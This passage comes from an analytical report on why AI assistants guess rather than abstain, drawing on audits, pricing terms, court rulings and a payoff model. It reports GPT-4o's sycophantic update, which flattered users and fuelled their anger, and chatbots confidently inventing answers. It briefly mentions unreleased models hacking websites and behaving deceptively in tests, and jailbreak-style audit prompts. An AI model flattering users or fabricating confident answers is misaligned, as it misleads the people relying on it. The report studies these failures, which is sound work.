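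Evidence about accuracy can turn confidence into a disadvantage. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned that the advisers had been wrong. When feedback on accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers remained influential whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in paying to see the record of an adviser who sounded confident. Programmers who use an assistant often find out within minutes whether its code runs, but someone who asks about a historical date may never find out that the answer was wrong.

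Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons questioned in 2018 whether people dislike uncertainty at all. Across eleven studies, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, people were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

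These findings are consistent with each other if people object mainly to advisers who seem not to know the subject. "There is a 70% chance of rain" admits uncertainty but sounds competent and helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella, while "I'm not sure" does neither. An assistant could therefore hedge more without annoying its users if it had a trustworthy probability to give them. This wouldn't help an assistant that abstains, because it gives users nothing specific to act on. However, Gaertig and Simmons asked about events that nobody could know in advance, and people may be less forgiving of uncertainty about a fact they expect an assistant to know.

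### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories and published datasets, but in one well-documented case users' reactions influenced a product in public use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

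The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user feedback had probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

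Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

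Within days, the company changed the model's standing instructions and began restoring the previous version. In its first public explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The episode shows that users' immediate reactions can shape an assistant's behaviour, and can outweigh expert doubts when a company decides what to release. It doesn't show that those reactions discouraged the model from saying "I don't know", because OpenAI didn't report that users gave such answers a thumbs-down or that the updated model guessed more often. Nahar and colleagues' satisfaction ratings make it plausible that users would mark such answers down, but their participants were rating prepared answers in a survey.

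According to OpenAI's account, before the episode the company used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, not to block releases. Afterwards it promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

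## What answering and abstaining are worth to the provider

In September 2025, soon after OpenAI released its preprint on hallucination, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, that people used to confident answers would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to 30% of questions. He also argued that a model needs much more computation to measure its own uncertainty, and that this would be too expensive for a consumer service that handles millions of questions a day.

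Xing described 30% as a conservative estimate based on the preprint, but the preprint doesn't estimate how often an assistant should abstain. Its closest figure is the hypothetical 20% error rate in the birthday example, which covers only one kind of rare fact. People also ask assistants to rewrite emails, fix code and explain photosynthesis. If one question in ten concerned a rare fact, and an assistant abstained on 30% of those, it would abstain on 3% of all questions.

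Some evidence also suggests that customers would not leave quickly. Nahar and colleagues' participants gave much the same overall rating to a system that declined 22% of questions as to one that always answered. But those ratings were opinions in a short survey, and Xing was predicting what customers would do.

Even if customers dislike abstentions, a provider also has to consider how often they catch wrong answers, and what it loses when they do.

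### A model of the provider's choice

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these quantities interact. Nobody has measured its terms for a real assistant.

- A correct answer is worth 1 to the provider.
- Customers notice a wrong answer with probability d, and each error they notice costs the provider L.
- An error that nobody notices pleases the customer as much as a correct answer, so it is also worth 1.
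- Abstaining costs the provider c, because it disappoints the customer.

If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − dL] = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L)

Abstaining is worth −c, so the provider gains by answering when

p > 1 − (1 + c)/(d(1 + L))

If customers notice every error and the provider loses nothing when the assistant abstains, this becomes L/(1 + L), the answer threshold t from the theory of scoring rules. With L = 3, the threshold is 0.75. The user's threshold stays at 0.75 in every row of the table below, because a false answer harms the user whether or not anyone traces the harm to the assistant.

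| Share of errors noticed (d) | Cost of abstaining (c) | Provider's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure and customers notice half of its errors. Answering is worth −0.6 to the user and +0.2 to the provider, so the user is better off if it abstains, but the provider is better off if it answers. In the bottom row, a wrong answer is worth −3 to the provider a quarter of the time and +1 the rest of the time. That averages to zero, so even an answer that is certain to be wrong is no worse for the provider than an abstention.

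A larger penalty for noticed errors can close the gap. With c = 0, the provider's threshold would return to 0.75 if a noticed error cost it 7 when customers notice half of all errors, or 15 when they notice a quarter. If one lawsuit raised the average cost of a noticed error to 30, the provider would be more cautious than the user, with a threshold of about 0.85 even with d at 0.25 and c at 0.2.

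The model treats every question separately, which probably makes guessing look better than it is. A customer who catches one invented date may stop trusting the others, and an error that goes unnoticed today may be found next month. Abstaining could also earn trust, in which case c would be negative. At d = 0.5, setting c to −0.2 raises the provider's threshold from 0.50 to 0.60.

### Experts who care about their reputation

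In the payoff model, anything that helps customers notice errors makes the provider more cautious. But in Backus and Little's model of human experts who want to seem competent (*I Don't Know*, 2020), checking whether an expert's answers were right isn't enough to make him admit ignorance, though checking whether the question was answerable can be.

Backus and Little's working paper (2018) opens with an example of a commercial pressure familiar from consulting, the pressure to sound certain. Daryl Morey told the writer Michael Lewis that he interviewed at McKinsey before he became a basketball executive, and that the interviewers said he wasn't certain enough in his opinions. When he replied that he wasn't certain, they pointed out that clients were paying half a million dollars a year.

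In the model, an expert is either competent or incompetent, and a question is either answerable or not. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable and otherwise learns nothing, while an incompetent expert never learns anything. The client hears the expert's reply, makes a decision and then judges the expert's competence. In the simplest version, the expert cares only about that judgement.

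A hypothetical example shows why experts would guess rather than admit ignorance. Suppose half of experts are competent, half of questions are answerable, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If all experts were honest, every incompetent expert and half of the competent ones would say "I don't know," so a client who heard it would put the chance of competence at one-third. The client would take a correct answer as proof of competence. An expert who doesn't know the answer and guesses would be right half the time. A wrong guess would show only that he didn't know, so the client would put his chance of competence at one-third. His average reputation would therefore be two-thirds if he guessed and one-third if he admitted ignorance.

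The client could discourage guessing by treating a wrong answer as proof of incompetence. Backus and Little rule this out because a competent expert with an unanswerable question is in the same position as an incompetent one and has the same reason to guess. The client therefore has no basis for blaming one more than the other. Their result depends on this restriction. They acknowledge that dropping it would allow more informative outcomes, but consider those outcomes contrived.

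A competent expert can tell when a question has no answer. If the client can find out afterwards whether the question was answerable, the expert can say "I don't know" and expect the check to show he was right. In the example, his reputation would then be at least one-half, while a confident answer would expose him as a bluffer. An incompetent expert can't tell which questions are answerable, so he may still guess. For every expert to be honest, the client must also learn the right answer, or the expert must care at least slightly about the quality of the decision. Even then, honesty is possible only under some conditions.

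Clients make worse decisions when an adviser bluffs than when the adviser admits ignorance. Backus and Little score a decision from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the truth. When two answers are equally likely, a client who knows that nobody has the answer can hedge and score 0.75, while one who acts on a confident guess scores 0.50 on average.

Someone using an AI assistant seldom learns whether a question was answerable. Trying another assistant may not help, because if the second one invents an answer, the question looks easy and the assistant that abstained looks incompetent. When Kalai and colleagues asked about PGGB, for example, three assistants sounded as if they knew, so one that admitted ignorance would have looked worse by comparison. An assistant can help the user partly judge how hard a question is by listing what it searched and what it failed to find.

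The comparison with experts is limited because Backus and Little's client judges a single reply, whereas a provider's assistant gives millions. Independent testers can measure the assistant's error rate across thousands of questions, and a high rate reveals a habit of guessing that a single wrong answer would not. But this testing protects users only if the people choosing an assistant look at error rates as well as accuracy.

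### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

How much an abstention costs the provider depends partly on how customers pay. A monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether the assistant answers or abstains, and an abstention may be slightly cheaper to produce because it is short. The provider loses money later if the abstention makes the customer less likely to renew. A wrong answer can have the same effect, so a subscription alone doesn't favour guessing.

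Developers who build on a model commonly pay for the amount of text it reads and writes, so a long invented answer earns the provider more than a one-line abstention, at least until the developer notices the errors. Advertising revenue depends on how much people use the assistant and what they ask about. An abstention might send someone to a search engine, where the provider can't show them advertisements, or it might lead to a longer exchange with room for more of them.

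These are deductions from how pricing works, and there is little evidence of what happens in practice. Providers do track usage. OpenAI measured it when testing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but didn't report results for abstention. No provider has published a test of how abstention affects retention or revenue.

Such a test would be fairly simple to design. A provider could randomly assign customers to versions of an assistant that differ only in the confidence threshold for answering. It would have to follow the customers through at least one renewal, so they have time to discover errors, and count wrong answers, complaints and refunds as well as income. Until someone publishes such a test, c is unknown for consumer assistants and could be positive or negative.

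### Payment for each resolved conversation

In customer service, one seller has published what it earns from each kind of reply. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers questions from its clients' customers. As of September 2026, Intercom charges clients $0.99 for each "outcome", at most once per conversation. A base plan for clients that use another company's help-desk software costs $49 a month and includes 50 outcomes.

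| What happens in the conversation | Charge to the client |
|---|---|
| The customer confirms that Fin's answer helped | $0.99 |
| Fin answers, and the customer is silent for 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Fin answers, and the customer leaves frustrated without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question, and the customer doesn't reply | None |
| The customer asks for a person | None |
| Fin hands over under the client's general escalation rules | None |
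| Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end in a hand-over | $0.99 |

Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It therefore earns as much from a wrong answer that the customer believes as from a right one, but nothing if the customer notices the error and comes back about it.

Suppose Fin has a 30% chance of answering correctly, and customers notice half of its errors and ask for more help. Answering then earns the provider about 64 cents on average, while handing over under a general escalation rule earns nothing. For billing, L and c in the payoff model are both zero, so the threshold is zero and a guess never earns less than an ordinary hand-over. Accuracy benchmarks have the same payoff structure.

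The incentive reverses when the client has written a procedure that ends with handing the case to a person. Intercom then earns the full 99 cents for the hand-over, more than it can expect from an uncertain answer. A seller can therefore make abstention profitable by charging for it, but Intercom charges only for hand-overs that the client planned in advance.

Intercom also charges for resolved phone calls. It counts a call as resolved if the caller asks a question, gets at least one answer based on the client's material, and the call then ends for any reason, so a call would count even if the caller lost signal or hung up in annoyance. For sales enquiries by chat or email, Intercom charges $9.99 if Fin classifies the prospect as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 if it doesn't, so Intercom earns about ten times as much from a doubtful case when Fin classifies the prospect as qualified.

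Intercom's executives defend charging for outcomes in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a promotional interview. They say it ties the company's income to its clients' success, and that clients can review what Fin resolved. This review is a real restraint, because a client who reads the transcripts may find false answers that its customers missed, which raises d, and may then cancel. Clients can also set their own escalation rules and a hard limit on the number of outcomes they pay for. A client on the base plan with fewer than 50 outcomes a month pays the same whatever Fin does.

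The terms set out what Intercom earns from each kind of conversation, but they don't show whether it has tuned Fin to guess. Testing that would require comparing Fin's error and hand-over rates with those of a similar agent sold at a flat fee.

### The cost of checking

Xing's point about computation depends on how an assistant measures its uncertainty. The two-answer agreement check roughly doubles the computation needed to write a reply, and methods that compare ten answers would multiply it by about ten. Using word probabilities takes much less computation because the model has already calculated them, and asking for a stated confidence adds only a little text. Training may make a separate check unnecessary, since GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without one.

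Providers have published little about what a reply costs them to produce, so outsiders can't tell how much a given check would add to that cost. The payoff model can still show when a check would be worth running. Suppose L is 3, customers notice half of all errors and abstaining costs nothing. Suppose also that a check picks out the one question in ten on which the assistant has only a 30% chance of being right. Answering those questions loses the provider 0.4 each on average, so abstaining on them saves 0.4. But the check has to run on all ten questions, so it saves only 0.04 per question. The provider gains only if checking a question costs less than 4% of what a correct answer is worth.

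Users lose 1.8 on average from each of those doubtful answers, because they suffer from all the errors, including the ones they don't notice. The check is therefore worth 0.18 per question to them. If it costs between 0.04 and 0.18, users would be better off with it even if they paid for it themselves, but a provider that had to pay for it wouldn't run it.

This supports a weaker version of Xing's claim. Checking can be unprofitable for providers even when its benefits exceed its cost, because they don't bear all the harm from errors, though cheaper checks would reduce the problem. Xing himself thought the extra computation was worthwhile in fields where mistakes are very expensive.

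### What courts have made companies pay

The law can make an error cost a company more than a customer's disappointment alone would. The best-known example is a small case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for wrong information from a chatbot on its website.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied within the 90 days and then spent months trying to get a partial refund. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

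Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view, a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

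The case shows that a company can owe money for a chatbot's false answer, but it is weak evidence that liability makes guessing unprofitable. The Civil Resolution Tribunal accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have taken the last-minute flights at full fare, so the false answer helped sell two tickets. The airline had to pay damages only for the difference between the full and reduced fares, and it kept the C$979.48 that the flights should have cost, including taxes and charges. Moffatt also had a screenshot and was willing to pursue the claim without a lawyer, and customers who lack either may recover nothing.

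Air Canada didn't say what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The order was against the airline, and the decision doesn't mention any outside supplier.

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled in a German case against Google itself over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Two related publishing companies had complained that a search for a company name together with the German word for a scam produced a summary that began with "Yes" and accused them of dubious practices, including luring customers into subscriptions. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The summaries cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

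Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know they should check AI-generated text against the links. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, partly because they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also held that a reader's ability to disprove a statement doesn't generally excuse whoever made it. The court observed that the feature would be much less useful if people generally regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link.

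People like a product that saves them the trouble of checking, but when they don't check, they don't notice its errors. A business, however, has a strong reason to look for false statements about itself, even when the people searching believe them. The publishers sent Google a warning on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

Google would also have lost relatively little by abstaining. It could have left out the summary and shown the ordinary links, and the court noted that people can use a search engine perfectly well without AI summaries. The court also thought Google could check a summary against its sources. A legal duty to check could make a provider do so even when the commercial payoff alone wouldn't justify it.

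The ruling's immediate cost to Google was limited. The court awarded no damages but issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, and Google has to pay 80% of the legal costs, according to the official German text, LG München I (2026). Security Management reported that Google would appeal and had told Ars Technica that the decision wasn't final.

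Other courts may not follow the Munich court. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The law firm Grünecker reports in its briefing *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that a Berlin court ruled on AI search days after the Munich ruling. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, finds that the Munich court and a second German court took different approaches to whether AI output is the provider's own statement.

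Courts have also punished people for relying on false information from an assistant. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. OpenAI wasn't a party. Lawyers owe the court a duty to check their citations, so the penalty falls on them and not on the company whose model wrote the citations. L for the lawyer is the fine and the damage to a career, while L for the provider may be no more than a cancelled subscription.

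### Regulators

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, and in 2026 it began investigating the leading AI companies. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

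The FTC inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. According to Curi, the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The published accounts don't mention wrong answers or abstention. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot, which is also a different complaint from hallucination.

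The request for marketing material could still matter, because consumer protection law judges companies on whether they delivered what they promised. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC had earlier asked OpenAI for all its advertisements and public statements about the accuracy of its products, and for any research on how well consumers understood them.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) also sought comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. The statement targets companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological ends, not those whose models guess for lack of information. But it rests on a broader premise. As Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarises it, AI companies have long marketed their products as tools that give the most reliable answer possible within technical and resource limits. The FTC hasn't proposed applying that premise to hallucination.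 If regulators did, a provider that advertised reliability while its assistant guessed would face more risk than one whose assistant admitted uncertainty.

### Business customers and insurance

Business customers may exert more pressure than regulators, because a company that offers the public an assistant can be liable for the assistant's errors. After a case like Moffatt's, an airline has reason to want a chatbot that says when it isn't sure and passes the question to staff. The airline can test rival products on its own questions before it buys, and ask the supplier to cover any losses from false answers. If the supplier agrees, it takes on part of the airline's L.

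Insurance affects the same calculation. A business whose policy covers claims over false AI answers pays only part of their cost, through its premiums. If the policy excludes such claims, the business pays them itself and so has more reason to demand caution from its supplier. An exclusion in the provider's own policy would raise L directly.

It is hard to judge how strong these pressures are because companies seldom publish their contracts. The Fin terms show one arrangement, in which the client decides when the agent should hand over but the seller gives up its 99 cents for most hand-overs. A buyer that wanted more caution could offer the same fee for a justified abstention as for a resolved conversation. It would then need a way to tell justified abstentions from unnecessary ones, similar to the check on difficulty that Backus and Little's experts needed before they would admit ignorance.

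## How often consumer assistants decline to answer

Outsiders can question an assistant and count how often it declines to answer, though they can't see what each abstention costs the provider. Journalists and fact-checkers have tested consumer assistants this way since 2024. By mid-2025, most of the assistants they tested almost never declined. The auditors were mainly interested in false answers, though, and seldom recorded why an assistant declined.

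### NewsGuard's monthly audits

NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and catalogues false claims in the news. Since July 2024, it has regularly tested leading chatbots on ten of those claims at a time. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts write three prompts for each claim. The neutral prompt is a question about the claim, the leading one is a request for details that assumes the claim is true, and the malicious one is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Ten chatbots therefore give 300 replies, and the analysts mark each one as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

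NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares assistants' replies in August 2024 and August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31% to 0%. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose 17 points, from 18% to 35%, and the share that debunked one rose 14 points, from 51% to 65%.

NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, just like a false claim. By that measure, the chatbots' fail rate fell from 49% to 35%. The press release (NewsGuard, 2025) gives both figures, but its subheading reads "average fail rate doubles", when only the rate of false claims doubled.

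The comparison also depends heavily on the months chosen. The table adds the first audit, as reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the two audits before August 2025, which covered eleven chatbots. The last two columns give scores in points per 100 replies, where a debunk earns 1 point, a non-response earns 0, and an error loses L points.

| Audit | False claim | Non-response | Debunk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
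|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 11 | −49 |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 33 | −3 |
| June 2025 | 28.5% | 11.5% | 60% | 31.5 | −25.5 |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 55 | 15 |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 30 | −40 |

The chatbots did worse in August 2025 than in August 2024 if a false claim does at least as much harm as a debunk does good. They did better than in July 2024 unless a false claim does nearly five times as much harm as a debunk does good. The best of the five months was July 2025, when chatbots declined only 5% of prompts. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that there was less breaking news that month. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the replies, so a single difficult claim can move a month's figures by up to ten percentage points.

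Results also differed between products. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, Inflection's chatbot repeated false claims in 57% of its replies in August 2025. Gemini's share rose over the year from 7% to 17%, or from two of 30 replies to five, while Claude's didn't change.

NewsGuard's non-response category mixes abstentions with policy refusals. Its two examples are "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question". The first is an abstention, but the second could be either. Declining a malicious prompt also counts as a non-response, though a provider may well want its assistant to refuse to write propaganda. A reply that repeats a false claim counts as misinformation even if it includes a warning.

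NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells testing services to AI companies, licenses its catalogue of claims to them, and has launched a rival chatbot. On its page about the audits, NewsGuard calls a chatbot that avoids questions about the news an "incomplete product". On the promotional page for its own chatbot, it says that the leading models spread false claims 35% of the time on average, which matches August 2025, the worst of the five months in the table. The company does give researchers fresh claims and prompts on request to run their own tests.

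### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test assistants for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They all used 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and some added questions about local news. Journalists then checked the answers.

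The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. On the shared questions, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, most often with sources, and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply.

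Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its data can show whether answers got worse as refusals became rarer.

| BBC data | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 362 | 237 |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
| Answers with any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Answers with a significant accuracy problem | 31% | 25% |
| The same, Gemini only | 46% | 25% |

Fewer refusals did not always mean more errors. Gemini gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the first round and none in the second, yet its accuracy improved more than any other assistant's. ChatGPT and Perplexity had hardly refused any questions in the first round, and their accuracy didn't improve.

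The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions of all the assistants in the second. The broadcasters also had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. That alone could have reduced the errors. The EBU's members compete with assistants for audiences and want regulators to act, but the decline in errors doesn't help their case.

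### Searching for an article that the assistant can't find

Neither audit set out to ask questions that the assistants couldn't answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University came closer in February 2025, in a test described in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found every article within the first three results. But some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers expected a tool to decline or express doubt when it couldn't find the source.

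The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 replies and never declined. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked it. Counting only wrong answers would have made Copilot look better than it was.

The two paid products, Perplexity Pro at $20 a month and Grok 3 at $40, each gave more correct answers than the same company's free version but also more wrong ones, mostly because they declined less often. This is the pattern to expect if providers think paying customers want an answer every time. But the comparison covers only two pairs of products, and Grok 3 was also a newer model than Grok 2, so the difference may have had nothing to do with price.

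### Audits in 2026

In July 2026 the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, with one neutral and one leading question about each story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Complete failures were less common for chatbots than for traditional search engines. A search engine failed completely if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The test used no malicious prompts, which made it easier than NewsGuard's monthly audits, so it doesn't show that chatbots had improved since August 2025.

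NPR classified the chatbots' replies as debunked, muddled or failed. Under its rules, "I can't tell whether this happened" would count as muddled or failed, so the results don't show how often the chatbots declined to answer.

The test did find a less visible form of abstention, in which a search engine leaves out the AI summary it can place above its links. Google showed a summary for all but three of the questions, while Bing showed one for fewer than half, and most of Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that had produced bad summaries, Bing no longer showed summaries for them. As in the Munich case against Google, users who get no summary still have the ordinary links, whereas a chatbot that abstains may leave them with nothing.

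Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, and that no model repeated the main falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive questions about British politics. But some models presented outdated information as current, or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Repeating the same questions avoids the main weakness of NewsGuard's monthly comparisons. However, Full Fact's scoring is too broad to measure abstention, because one criterion, transparency, covers admitting uncertainty, citing good sources and separating fact from opinion.

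In a separate analysis dated 28 August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims, both before and after it published articles about them. The earlier errors are more relevant here because an assistant may have had no reliable source to find if nobody had yet checked the claim. Saying so would have been the best reply.

### Why non-responses became rarer

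NewsGuard blames live web search. An assistant that can look up today's news no longer has to say that its training data ends too early, but it may find only false reports. In June 2025, posts online claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran during Iran's war with Israel, and some established news outlets repeated the claim. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports that six of eleven chatbots presented it as fact when NewsGuard asked a neutral question. To disprove it, NewsGuard had to check the flight histories and contact the tracking website. A chatbot that couldn't do this could still have said that it was unable to confirm the story, though NewsGuard would have marked that as a failure.

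Web search doesn't fully explain when chatbots stopped declining prompts. NewsGuard's *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) already described chatbots as having real-time web access, but they still declined 11.5% of prompts that June, then none in August. Some companies may have extended search to more questions over the summer, or information about the claims tested in August may have been easier to find.

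Assistants that can search don't always do so. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and it replied, "That didn't happen". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when the Tow Center tried the same question two days after the raid. Searching uses computing power and slows the reply, so automated systems decide which questions need it. Without a search, the assistant had no information about that day's events, and it could have said so.

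Looser rules on political subjects probably explain more of the decline. Axios reports that in 2024 most chatbots had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics, and that their makers later had them answer more. "Most questions" is an exaggeration, at least for NewsGuard's prompts, since the chatbots answered 69% of those in August 2024. But other evidence also suggests that chatbots declined some questions because they were political. In the Tow Center's test, Gemini declined questions about articles that seemed political, with a message that it couldn't help with "elections and political figures right now". *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of how models predicted the popularity of candidates in the 2024 American election, found that one Claude model refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The study conjectures that such refusals come from deliberate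 safeguards against election misinformation. Ignorance seems an unlikely cause, since it would probably affect both candidates.

Even before non-responses disappeared from NewsGuard's audits, chatbots may also have rarely declined to answer because they didn't know. In an earlier Tow Center test, published in November 2024, ChatGPT rarely declined even when it couldn't identify the source of a quotation. Many of the non-responses that disappeared were therefore probably policy refusals. NewsGuard says chatbots used to cite the end of their training data or refuse to discuss sensitive topics, but it doesn't say how often they did each.

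Some policy refusals remain. In the EBU study, Copilot's response to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK described the Frosta case, a major news story about a doctor accused of abusing patients, as "off-limits". *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that newer models declined political requests at rates of 1% for GPT-5.5, 3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Grok 4.3.

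Gemini may have refused less often and made fewer errors in the BBC's data because its models improved. Improvement can't explain why the chatbots NewsGuard tested in August 2025 answered every question, because more than a third of their answers were false.

Competition is the most important explanation for the commercial argument, but it has the least evidence. A provider might loosen its rules because it fears losing users to a rival that answers more, because an election is over, or because its assistant can now search the web. The assistant's replies would look the same in each case. NewsGuard asked all ten companies to comment on its 2025 findings, and none responded.

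### What an audit would have to record

To distinguish questions an assistant declines because it can't find the answer from those it declines because the subject is sensitive, auditors would need to vary these two factors separately.

| | Harmless subject | Sensitive subject |
|---|---|---|
| Answer easy to find | No good reason to decline | Policy refusal |
| No answer available | Abstention | Could be either |

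NewsGuard's prompts mostly belong in the right-hand column, where the reasons are hardest to separate. A question about an obscure researcher's birthday would belong at the bottom left. If an assistant began answering such questions without getting more of them right, looser political rules couldn't explain the change.

The auditors would also have to record whether the assistant searched the web, what it found and whether a reliable source existed at the time. When it declined, they could ask for its best guess, as the Maastricht researchers did with their students. If the guesses were mostly wrong, the assistant was right to decline.

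Hedged answers and objections to the question need their own categories. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and *AbstentionBench* count an objection to the question as an abstention. Under that rule, many of the replies that NewsGuard marked as debunks of leading prompts would be abstentions, and the abstention rate for August 2025 would be well above zero.

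Combining refusals with answers can distort other results too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far models shift their stated positions towards those of the user. On climate change, Google's Gemma scored 0.20 when the researchers left refusals out and 0.69 when they scored each refusal as a neutral answer. The scores differed because the users Gemma refused to answer were sceptical about climate change.

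Finally, such an audit would need far more questions than NewsGuard asks. An assistant that declined 0.5% of the time, the rate in the EBU study, would have about an 86% chance of answering 30 prompts without declining once. Even if all 300 replies in August 2025 were independent, a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

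## Selective prediction as a remedy

A provider that wants its assistant to abstain more often doesn't have to retrain the model. It can add a filter that withholds answers likely to be wrong, an approach known as selective prediction. For each question, the system takes four steps:

1. The model writes an answer, which the user doesn't see yet.
2. The system estimates the probability that the answer is right.
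3. It compares the estimate with a threshold that the provider has chosen.
4. It shows the answer if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise it abstains or hands the question over to a person.

The provider can move the threshold at any time, and one model can serve customers with different needs.

### Chow's rule

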